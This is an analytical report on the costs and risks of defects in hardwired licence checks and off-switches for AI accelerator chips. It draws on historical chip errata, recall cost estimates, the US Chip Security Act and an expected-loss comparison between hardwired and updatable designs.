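Damage to a company's reputation is harder to price, and share prices are a poor guide to it. CRN's *Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's shares fell nearly 7% in after-hours trading on the day in August 2024 when the company confirmed a correction to its Blackwell chip. The fall erased more than $200 billion in market value. But Quartz suggests that investors had hoped for better financial results, and the fall had shrunk to 3.7% by the middle of the next day.

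### Blackwell: a flaw corrected before volume production

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's Blackwell chip worked but that a design flaw had kept its yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault" (TechCentral, 2024). Halving the yield roughly doubles the cost of making each working chip.

Capacity's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, found the Blackwell flaw late but before mass production. Nvidia corrected it by changing the masks, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024) describes as a respin of some of the chip's layers. Huang said the chip needed no functional changes.

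Accounts of the delay differ. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Fierce Sensors, moved its estimate for the start of production from the middle of the third quarter of 2024 to the middle of the fourth, a delay of about three months. Nvidia told investors that shipments would begin in the fourth quarter. Fortune (2024) considered this late but consistent with the company's earlier plan for the second half of the year. But TechCentral reports that Nvidia had earlier promised the second quarter.

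The cost is also hard to isolate. Nvidia reported in a filing with the US securities regulator that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the quarter to July 2024. It attributed the fall mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products in its sales. Game Industry Library, summarizing Nvidia's quarterly report, puts the provisions at $908 million.

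This is probably an upper limit, because the $908 million may cover all of Nvidia's products. The company's next quarterly report gives a company-wide total of $865 million, compared with $681 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Nvidia therefore sets aside large sums for unsaleable stock even without a flaw like Blackwell's. The delay also left no visible gap in sales. Data-centre revenue rose from $26.3 billion to $30.8 billion in the next quarter, because customers kept buying the older Hopper chips.

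Nvidia had nothing to recall because factory tests could separate working chips from defective ones. It had sent working samples to customers. Such sorting would not help with a logic error in a licence check.

### Cougar Point: $700 million after three weeks on sale

On 31 January 2011, Intel announced a design error in Cougar Point, a support chip that connects the processor to disk drives and other devices. The error could cause some of the disk connections to degrade over time. Computers containing the chip had been shipping for 22 days. *Intel has late metal fix for design error* (Clarke, 2011) reports that the chip had passed rigorous functional tests by Intel and computer makers, and that the problem could appear in a low percentage of chips.

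Intel stopped shipments and corrected the error with a late change to the metal layers. It had begun manufacturing the new version by the day of the announcement. It expected to deliver the first corrected chips in late February and to reach full volume in April.

Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million. It also expected to lose about $300 million in revenue that quarter, but no significant amount over the full year, so it must have thought that most customers would wait or that it could make up the sales.

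After inflation, the repair bill was about the same as the $475 million Pentium charge, even though Intel caught this error much sooner. One reason is that Intel had already been supplying computer makers before the computers went on sale. Intel expected the error to reduce its gross margin by four percentage points in the last quarter of 2010 and two points in the first quarter of 2011. With revenue of roughly $11.5 billion a quarter, those reductions equal about $460 million and $230 million, so about two-thirds of the bill fell in the quarter before the launch. Intel also promised to support any necessary replacement of motherboards or whole systems, which can cost much more than a support chip.

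The market research firm Semico (2011) thought the problem with Intel's Cougar Point chips was less serious than it looked, because few of them were in use and their design was simpler than a processor's. It added that Intel had been very careful with its products since the Pentium affair. Intel offered to take the Cougar Point chips back straight away, although most of them would probably never have failed.

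### Barcelona and Opteron: two errors at AMD

AMD's Barcelona server processors and the related Phenom desktop processors had a logic error involving the translation lookaside buffer, a small memory that holds recent translations from program addresses to physical ones. In rare circumstances the error could corrupt data or make the computer hang. It became public in late 2007, soon after sales began. AMD held back most of the server chips and offered a BIOS update that avoided the error but slowed the processor by roughly 10%. It released a corrected version of the chips in the spring of 2008. AMD was losing money for other reasons at the time, so it is hard to separate the cost of the error from its other losses.

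In 2006 AMD recalled about 3,000 Opteron processors because a particular sequence of floating-point operations could produce wrong results. Only some units seem to have failed, either because factory tests had missed a manufacturing fault or because the design left too little electrical margin. Narayanasamy and colleagues call this a design error, but a logic error would have affected every chip of the same stepping, and AMD had sold far more than 3,000 Opterons. If the chips were worth $1,000 each, replacing them would have cost about $3 million. A recall can be this cheap when the maker can identify a small group of faulty chips.

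| Case | Type of fault | When the maker caught it | Correction | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron, 2006 | Probably electrical or manufacturing | After sale | Recall of about 3,000 chips | Little or none | About $3 million, at an assumed $1,000 each |
| Barcelona and Phenom, 2007–08 | Logic | Soon after sales began | BIOS update, then a respin | A few months | Hard to separate from other losses |
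| Cougar Point, 2011 | Electrical | 22 days after computers began shipping | Metal-only respin, repairs and replacements | 4 weeks to first deliveries, over 2 months to full volume | $700 million, plus $300 million in lost revenue that quarter |
| Blackwell, 2024 | Yield | Before volume production | Respin of some layers | Up to about 3 months | Up to $908 million |

Of these four, only the Barcelona error was clearly a mistake in logic, the kind that formal verification could catch. The costs don't rise consistently with the time it took to find each fault, because the products and companies were so different. Nvidia set aside more for a flaw it caught before volume production than Intel did for the Pentium, but Nvidia's $908 million was only 3% of one quarter's revenue. A better way to see how timing affects the cost is to take one chip and change only the date of discovery.

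### A defect in a million AI accelerators

Suppose a company has sold a million AI accelerators and then finds a logic error in their hardwired licence check. Software can't work around the error, so the company has to make corrected chips and replace the ones it sold.

The price of a replacement is uncertain. A headline on Wccftech reports a forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that the price of a Vera Rubin rack will reach $9.1 million. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so the price per accelerator is

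$9.1 million ÷ 72 = $126,000

This figure is an analyst's forecast, not a published price, and it includes a share of the rack's other processors, networking and cooling. If technicians could replace only the accelerators, and the accelerators made up half the rack's price, replacement would cost half as much.

At $126,000 each, a million replacements would be worth $126 billion, but Nvidia would pay much less to produce them. Its gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware, so production took 25.2% of revenue. At that ratio, the replacements would cost about $32 billion to make, or $32,000 each. The Wccftech headline also puts the price of the accelerators' memory at $53 per gigabyte. The memory in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would therefore cost about $15,000, almost half of the production cost.

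The table adds the other costs. It uses an assumed useful life of five years for an accelerator, so a month without one costs one-sixtieth of its price, or about $2,100.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | $30 million for a full set | $0.03 billion |
| Engineering and re-verification | 100 person-years at $300,000 | $0.03 billion |
| Replacements, at production cost | 25.2% of the selling price | $32 billion |
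| Replacements, at selling price | $126,000 each | $126 billion |
| Labour and transport | $1,000 per accelerator | $1 billion |
| Downtime after a false permit | One month | $2 billion |
| Downtime after a false denial | 11 months on average | $23 billion |

The lower figure for replacements applies if the maker has spare capacity, and the higher one if every replacement takes the place of a sale. The higher figure is probably more realistic at present. Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supply and capacity by October 2026, including $203 billion for its next financial year, which suggests that it expects to sell nearly everything it can make.

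Capacity also determines how long owners would wait. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, so accelerators worth $126 billion represent

$126 billion ÷ $107.6 billion × 3 months = 3.5 months

of its entire data-centre output. Nvidia could hardly stop supplying all its other customers. If it used a quarter of its output for replacements, they would take 14 months, and if it used a tenth, they would take almost three years. At the rate at which it sold Vera Rubin in that platform's first quarter, a million would take 19 months. The respin would come before any of this and might take another three months.

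Downtime depends heavily on the kind of error. After a false permit, the old accelerators keep working, so owners lose them only during the exchange. The table assumes this takes about a month, which is how long Nvidia's largest customers needed to bring new Vera Rubin systems into production. After a false denial that affects every licence, the accelerators are idle from the start. If Nvidia used a quarter of its output for replacements, the average owner would wait three months for the respin, seven months for a replacement and one month for installation.

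Nvidia could afford the recall. Producing the replacements would use about half of its net profit for the latest quarter, which was $65.3 billion. The Pentium charge, by comparison, was about 12% of Intel's pre-tax profit for a whole year. Time would be a harder problem, because delivering a million accelerators would take at least several months no matter how much Nvidia spent.

### The same defect found earlier

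The table shows what the same error would have cost if somebody had found it sooner. It assumes that the accelerator sells about 53,000 units a month, the rate of Vera Rubin's first quarter, and values replacements at the selling price.

| When the maker finds the defect | Masks and engineering | Accelerators to replace | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before production | $60 million | None | None |
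| One month after sales begin | $60 million | 53,000 | $6.7 billion |
| After a million sales | $60 million | 1,000,000 | $126 billion |

A three-month delay could postpone another $20 billion in sales in each case. Intel avoided most of this cost with the Pentium by continuing to sell faulty chips while it prepared a corrected version. The maker of an AI accelerator might be tempted to do the same if it found a false permit, because customers would have no reason to complain. Each month of continued sales would then add $6.7 billion to the cost of a later recall.

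A false permit could also go unnoticed for years, as most of the security errors described earlier did, and a successful accelerator could sell more than a million units within two years.

### Other fleets and partial recalls

Replacement cost is proportional to the number of accelerators and to the share that the maker replaces. The next table again uses the selling price. Its 30% column is roughly the largest share of Pentiums that Intel's $475 million could have covered, by Gwennap's estimate of the cost per chip.

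| Accelerators in use | 10% replaced | 30% replaced | All replaced | Nvidia's entire output needed to replace all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion | $13 billion | 11 days |
| 1 million | $13 billion | $38 billion | $126 billion | 3.5 months |
| 5 million | $63 billion | $190 billion | $632 billion | 18 months |

A full recall of 100,000 accelerators owned by a single company would be expensive but quick. Recalling five million would take a year and a half, even if Nvidia sold nothing else to data centres. By then Nvidia would have introduced at least one new architecture, and many owners would probably prefer to wait for it.

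If a false denial blocked every licence, all the owners would ask for a replacement. But with a false permit, owners who wanted to break the rule would keep their chips, and the chips returned would mostly come from owners who didn't intend to exploit the error. A partial recall could therefore cost billions of dollars without solving most of the regulator's problem.

These costs give a rough idea of what extra verification is worth. The chance of a serious defect in a security block was estimated earlier at 0.1% to 5%. Replacing a fleet of a million chips would cost $126 billion, so the expected cost of a defect is $126 million to $6.3 billion. Ten more person-years of verification would cost about $3 million, which even at the low end would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a defect by one-fortieth. This assumes that the maker would have to replace every chip. If no law required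 it to correct a false permit, the maker would pay for the extra verification while the regulator received most of the benefit.

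## What could be done about a defective governance mechanism, and is hardwiring worth the risk?

Replacing a million AI accelerators could cost $126 billion, so a regulator who learned of a defect in the chips' licence check would first look for a cheaper response. The regulator could tolerate the defect, compensate for it with inspections or software, or switch the check off. Which of these works depends mostly on whether the defect causes false denials or false permits.

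### Living with false denials

Suppose that a fleet of a million accelerators refuses 2,000 genuine licences a day, the rate calculated earlier for one error in a million checks. An accelerator that costs $126,000 and lasts five years costs about $2.90 an hour. If each refusal idled one accelerator for an hour, the owners would lose about $2 million a year, which would hardly justify a recall.

But accelerators training a large model work in step, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If the fleet were training ten models on 100,000 accelerators each, every training run would stop about 200 times a day, which no owner could tolerate.

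Software could prevent most of these stops. ECDSA, the signature scheme in Petrie's main design, normally uses a new random number for each signature, so the regulator can sign the same nonce again and get a different, equally valid signature. If failures are independent, two signatures in a row would fail only once in a trillion attempts. The regulator could also run each signature through a simulation of the faulty circuit and send only those the chip will accept. Both methods assume that the block keeps its nonce after a refusal and waits for another licence.

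Neither method helps if the block rejects every licence, for example because its stored public key is wrong. The chips then stay idle until somebody replaces them, unless the designers included a way to turn off the check.

### Living with false permits

A regulator might tolerate a false permit that is very hard to trigger. But if something as simple as an all-zero signature triggers it, a regulator who tolerates it can't enforce the rule against any owner who has heard about it.

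Inspections are an alternative. If the million accelerators were in 100 data centres, each with ten inspectors costing $300,000 a year per person, inspections would cost $300 million a year. Over five years that is $1.5 billion, or about 1% of the cost of replacing the chips. These numbers are only illustrative, but inspections would probably still be cheaper than a recall at ten times the cost.

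However, inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Petrie wants an off-switch partly because chips can be stolen or smuggled to places with little oversight, and inspections can't make up for a defect in those chips. Similarly, a software remedy works only if the owner installs it.

### Who pays, and whether an agreement survives

| Response | Who pays after a false permit | Who pays after a false denial |
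|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the defect | The regulator, through use it cannot control | Owners, through idle chips |
| Compensate for it | Whoever funds the inspections | The regulator, by reissuing licences, and owners, through delays |
| Switch the mechanism off | The regulator, who loses what control remained | The regulator, who loses control so that owners can work |
| Replace the chips | The maker or the owners, depending on the law | Probably the maker, because every owner would demand it |

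The damage to an agreement can be worse than the financial cost. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computation they use for training, and both rely on the same licence check. If a false permit becomes public, neither can show that it never used the defect. Every chip has had the defect since it left the factory, so the discovery also casts doubt on all the mechanism's earlier reports. The countries would need other evidence, such as inspection records or electricity bills, to establish what had happened.

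A false denial doesn't allow any forbidden use, so it leaves the earlier record intact. It can still damage trust if one country suspects the other of causing it on purpose, particularly if only its own chips stop.

The country that finds a false permit first has a reason to keep quiet and use it. Even honest parties may want to delay publication, because everyone else would learn from it what to try. Kaspersky and Qualcomm waited 13 months before publishing the details of a permanent flaw. An agreement could require each party to report defects to the other in confidence, but a party that broke this rule would be hard to catch.

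### Two features that makers switched off

Chipmakers have switched off defective features in processors already sold. Intel did this with TSX, its transactional memory feature, which lets several parts of a program change shared data without first locking it. If the processor detects a conflict, it undoes the work.

Vumetric's *Intel sticks another nail in the coffin of TSX* (2021) recounts that in 2014 Intel turned TSX off in its Haswell and some Broadwell processors because of an erratum that could make the system behave unpredictably. Later processors had a different error, which affected the order of memory operations. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Disables TSX for More CPUs via Microcode Updates* reports that Intel seems to have known about this error since June 2018. Intel released a microcode update that October but did not disable TSX by default until June 2021. Intel's *Performance Monitoring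 Impact of TSX Memory Ordering Issue* lists sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors among those affected.

After the 2021 update, every transaction that a program starts with the main TSX instruction fails immediately (Red Hat, *Intel June 2021 Microcode Update*, 2021). Programs still work, but more slowly, because any transaction can fail and programmers have to provide an alternative. Intel said that programs which had benefited from TSX "might experience a change in performance". De Maesschalck (2021) cites Intel's claims that TSX made some programs up to 40% faster and certain database tests four to five times as fast. Without TSX, a program that had gained the full 40% would lose 29% of its speed, and a database that had run five times as fast would lose 80%. These are upper limits based on Intel's claims, not measured losses, and De Maesschalck expected little effect on ordinary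 consumers.

Researchers did measure the loss in the other case, a flaw they named GhostWrite in the C910 processor. T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba, designed the C910 with a vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) describes how researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found the flaw by running the same instructions on five processors and investigating whenever one gave a different result. The flaw let an ordinary program read and change any part of the computer's physical memory.

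The only remedy for GhostWrite was to disable the vector unit. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reports that this removes about half of the processor's instructions and increases running time by up to 77%. The researchers also found that an ordinary program could halt T-Head's C906 processor, and they identified no workable remedy for that flaw. The owner of a chip with a defective licence check and no off switch would be in much the same position as the owner of a C906.

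### Why an off switch is itself a weakness

Turning off TSX or the vector unit made the processor safer and slower, but turning off a licence check gives an attacker what they want. An off switch helps only with false denials, not false permits, and designers would have to decide whether to include one before they knew which kind of defect they had.

An off switch that reached every block would also remove the protection of having thousands of them, because an attacker would only need to operate the switch.

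The designers could make the switch respond only to a signed command from the regulator. But if the circuit that checks the signature is defective, it might accept a forged command or refuse a real one. A separate checking circuit would avoid this, but it could have its own defect. Somebody could also steal the signing key. Petrie suggests two precautions for the keys that sign licences, which would also suit an off switch: requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft does not unlock them all.

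Designers would also have to decide whether to make the switch reversible. Red Hat notes that software developers can turn TSX back on, although it does not recommend this for production use. An owner might be able to flip a reversible switch on a licence check too. A burned fuse is harder to reverse, but if the regulator burned it by mistake, or because an owner had faked a false denial, the chip would be unrestricted for the rest of its life.

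A less risky option is to issue licences with a very large allowance. If a block wrongly refused some licences, the regulator could send one that lasted for months, so the chip would rarely need another. The allowance returns to zero at the next restart, so the regulator would regain control then. This option adds no new circuit, but it works only if the block accepts at least some licences.

### Circuits that makers can program after sale

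Another approach is to build in a small programmable circuit that watches for errors nobody has discovered yet. Sarangi and colleagues proposed one in *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware*. It works as follows:

1. Before tape-out, the designers connect the circuit to signals inside the processor that are likely to play a part in errors.
2. When the maker discovers an error after sale, it works out which combination of signals occurs just before the error.
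3. The maker sends customers this combination as a patch, and the processor loads it.
4. When the combination occurs, the circuit makes the processor discard its current work and try again, or run a special routine that avoids the error.

The circuit can recognise errors whose conditions all occur at the same time, which made up about two-thirds of the important errors that Sarangi and colleagues studied. It is less effective at recognising errors that depend on the order of events. Sarangi and colleagues estimated that the circuit would add about 0.05% to the processor's area and 0.5% to its wiring. Narayanasamy and colleagues likewise found that monitoring a limited set of signals could detect most errors in released processors.

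In *SPECS*, Hicks and colleagues describe a circuit that checks general rules about the processor's protected state, such as when a privileged register may change, so it can catch errors that nobody knows about. They recreated 14 security errors in an open-source processor, and the circuit protected against 12 of them while adding less than 5% to the processor's area.

Even the larger overhead would be acceptable in a licence check. Five per cent of a 40,000-transistor security block is 2,000 transistors. Across 10,000 blocks, that adds 20 million transistors, or 0.025% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. A patch could easily handle the error with zeros, because the trigger is visible in the input. A wrong public key would be harder to patch, since the patch circuit would have to supply the right key itself.

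A programmable circuit that can change the outcome of a licence check also gives attackers a new way to defeat the check. Designers could limit the danger by letting patches refuse licences but never approve them. Anyone who stole the patch-signing key could then cause false denials but not false permits. However, patches could then correct only false permits, which owners have little reason to fix. The chip would therefore have to refuse to start without the latest patch, and that hardwired rule could also have a defect.

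### The case for hardwiring and the case for updates

Petrie considers firmware the fastest way to introduce an off-switch and has proposed a firmware design himself. He prefers hardwired blocks for later chips because firmware relies on a few security circuits, and someone with a laboratory could attack those "single points of failure". He also hardwires the regulator's public key, because a key written into the chip after manufacture could be set wrongly, by accident or on purpose.

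This argument concerns physical attacks on individual chips. Petrie acknowledges that stealing the regulator's private keys would still defeat the whole mechanism, and that destroying them would permanently disable the chips. With firmware, the maker could recover from either event by distributing a new public key.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which Petrie wrote with Aarne, puts more weight on the ability to change the rules in chips already in use. The CNAS report, which Aarne also co-wrote, proposes starting with firmware on existing security hardware and moving to stronger hardware later. These proposals come from overlapping groups of authors and differ mainly in whether they prioritize resisting physical attack, changing the rules or starting soon.

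Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, urges caution about on-chip mechanisms in general. One reason for caution is that a hardwired rule could be out of date by the time most chips enforced it. Petrie writes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take longer still to displace old ones.

Nvidia took the firmest position against hardwiring in August 2025, when it rejected built-in kill switches as permanent flaws. It has since accepted some software monitoring. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company will require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its chip-tracking technology. This is consistent with its earlier objection, because Nvidia can correct or withdraw tracking software, and the software need not be able to stop the chip.

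### What the US Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would be the first US law to require something like a governance mechanism for exported AI chips, but it would not require the mechanism to be hardwired. The original Senate bill (Cotton 2025, *Chip Security Act*) allowed a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. It also would have ordered a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work, which could have led to a kill switch.

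A July 2025 redraft, *Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), dropped that part of the study and added limits on what the law requires of the department. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, kept similar limits. The department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Regular inspections or sworn statements could be enough, as could a "ping" system, which estimates a chip's location from how long a signal takes to reach it and return. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, says this method is accurate to about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

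Nothing in the June text of the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. But the text doesn't forbid companies to build either one, and it leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. The Center for AI Safety therefore overstates the text when it says that the Act prohibits kill switches.

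Two other provisions suit mechanisms that can be updated. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the reporting rules must allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. A company could repair software within weeks, but not a defect in fixed circuits. The department must also review the requirements every year for several years and examine each time whether a method could introduce new vulnerabilities.

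Opponents consider that last risk serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, cites the Clipper chip as a warning and doubts that location checks would be reliable at scale. The Clipper comparison is weaker for a ping system than for a licence check, because Clipper put its mechanism in hardware and a ping system can run in software.

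By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). According to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to put it in the final version, and the text changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

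A requirement closer to Petrie's proposal may follow. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. The Act itself could reveal that someone had diverted a chip, but could not disable the chip.

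### When hardwiring has the lower expected loss

A hardwired mechanism risks a defect that nobody can correct cheaply. An updatable mechanism risks an attacker taking control of its updates. A simple way to compare them is to multiply the chance of each event by its cost:

loss from hardwiring = *p* × *C*

loss from updates = *q* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the hardwired design has a serious defect, *C* is the cost of replacing the chips, *q* is the chance that somebody takes over the updates while the chips are in use, and *H* is the harm this would do. The losses are equal when

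*q* = *p* × *C* ÷ *H*

If *q* is higher than this, hardwiring has the lower expected loss. If it is lower, updates do.

The earlier estimates put *p* between 0.1% and 5%, and *C* at $126 billion for a million accelerators. The harm *H* could vary widely. An attacker who stopped every chip for a month would cost the owners about $2.1 billion, or $2,100 per chip. One who damaged the chips beyond repair could force the owners to replace the whole fleet. Misuse of the chips could do even more harm, and the last row of the table uses $1 trillion as an example. The table shows the value of *q* at which the preference reverses.

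| Harm from a compromised update | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1 billion (fleet idle for a month) | 6% | 60% | Never |
| $126 billion (fleet needs replacing) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| $1 trillion (misuse) | 0.013% | 0.13% | 0.63% |

In the top right cell, even if a compromise were certain to happen, it would cost less than the expected cost of replacement, so hardwiring never has the lower loss. If replacements cost only their production price of $32 billion, all these values fall to about a quarter of their size.

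The bottom row seems to favour hardwiring strongly, but it counts the harm from misuse on only one side. A dishonest owner could use a false permit in a hardwired check to do the same things, perhaps for years before anyone noticed. If a hardwired defect would also lead to $1 trillion of harm, the reversal point for *p* = 1% is

1% × ($126 billion + $1 trillion) ÷ $1 trillion = 1.1%

instead of 0.13%. When the possible misuse is very harmful, the replacement cost therefore hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether a defect or a compromise is more likely. (This leaves out ordinary errors in the updatable mechanism, which an owner could also exploit until the maker corrected them.)

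The evidence doesn't settle which is more likely. AMD's processors had a faulty signature check on microcode updates for about eight years before the company disclosed it, so *q* is not negligible. But this is one known failure among an unknown number of update systems, which isn't enough to estimate a rate.

The fixed part of an updatable mechanism, which checks the updates, can have an uncorrectable defect too. If the chance of this is *r*, the reversal point in the table becomes

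*q* = (*p* − *r*) × *C* ÷ *H*

With *p* at 1%, *r* at 0.5% and *H* at $126 billion, hardwiring has the lower loss once *q* exceeds 0.5%. If *r* is as large as *p*, updates offer no advantage. The boot ROM errors in Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm chips suggest that *r* could be substantial. A company that chooses updates therefore has as much reason to verify its update loader as it would have to verify a hardwired licence check.

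The comparison also changes if the regulator would not replace every chip. Suppose that nine-tenths of serious defects are false permits, that the regulator responds to these with $1.5 billion of inspections, and that the rest are false denials that affect every licence. Replacing the fleet after such a false denial would cost about $150 billion, including labour and downtime. With *p* at 1%, the expected loss from hardwiring is

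0.9% × $1.5 billion + 0.1% × $150 billion = $164 million

compared with $1.26 billion if the regulator always replaced the fleet. The reversal point for a harm of $126 billion falls from 1% to 0.13%. False denials account for more than 90% of the remaining loss, although they are the rarer defect in this example. This calculation favours hardwiring only if inspectors can find the chips, and a regulator who could rely on that would have less need for a mechanism on the chip.

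Regulators and companies can also lower *p* and *q*. If two parties had to sign every update, and each had an independent 5% chance of losing its key to the same attacker, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. For a hardwired design, a trial period in firmware could reveal badly written rules before engineers built them into circuits, which is an argument for stages like those CNAS proposes. The trial would not test the later circuit's RTL, so engineers would also have to run that RTL on FPGAs with real licences. If these trials cut *p* from 1% to 0.5%, the expected cost of replacing a million accelerators would fall by $630 million.
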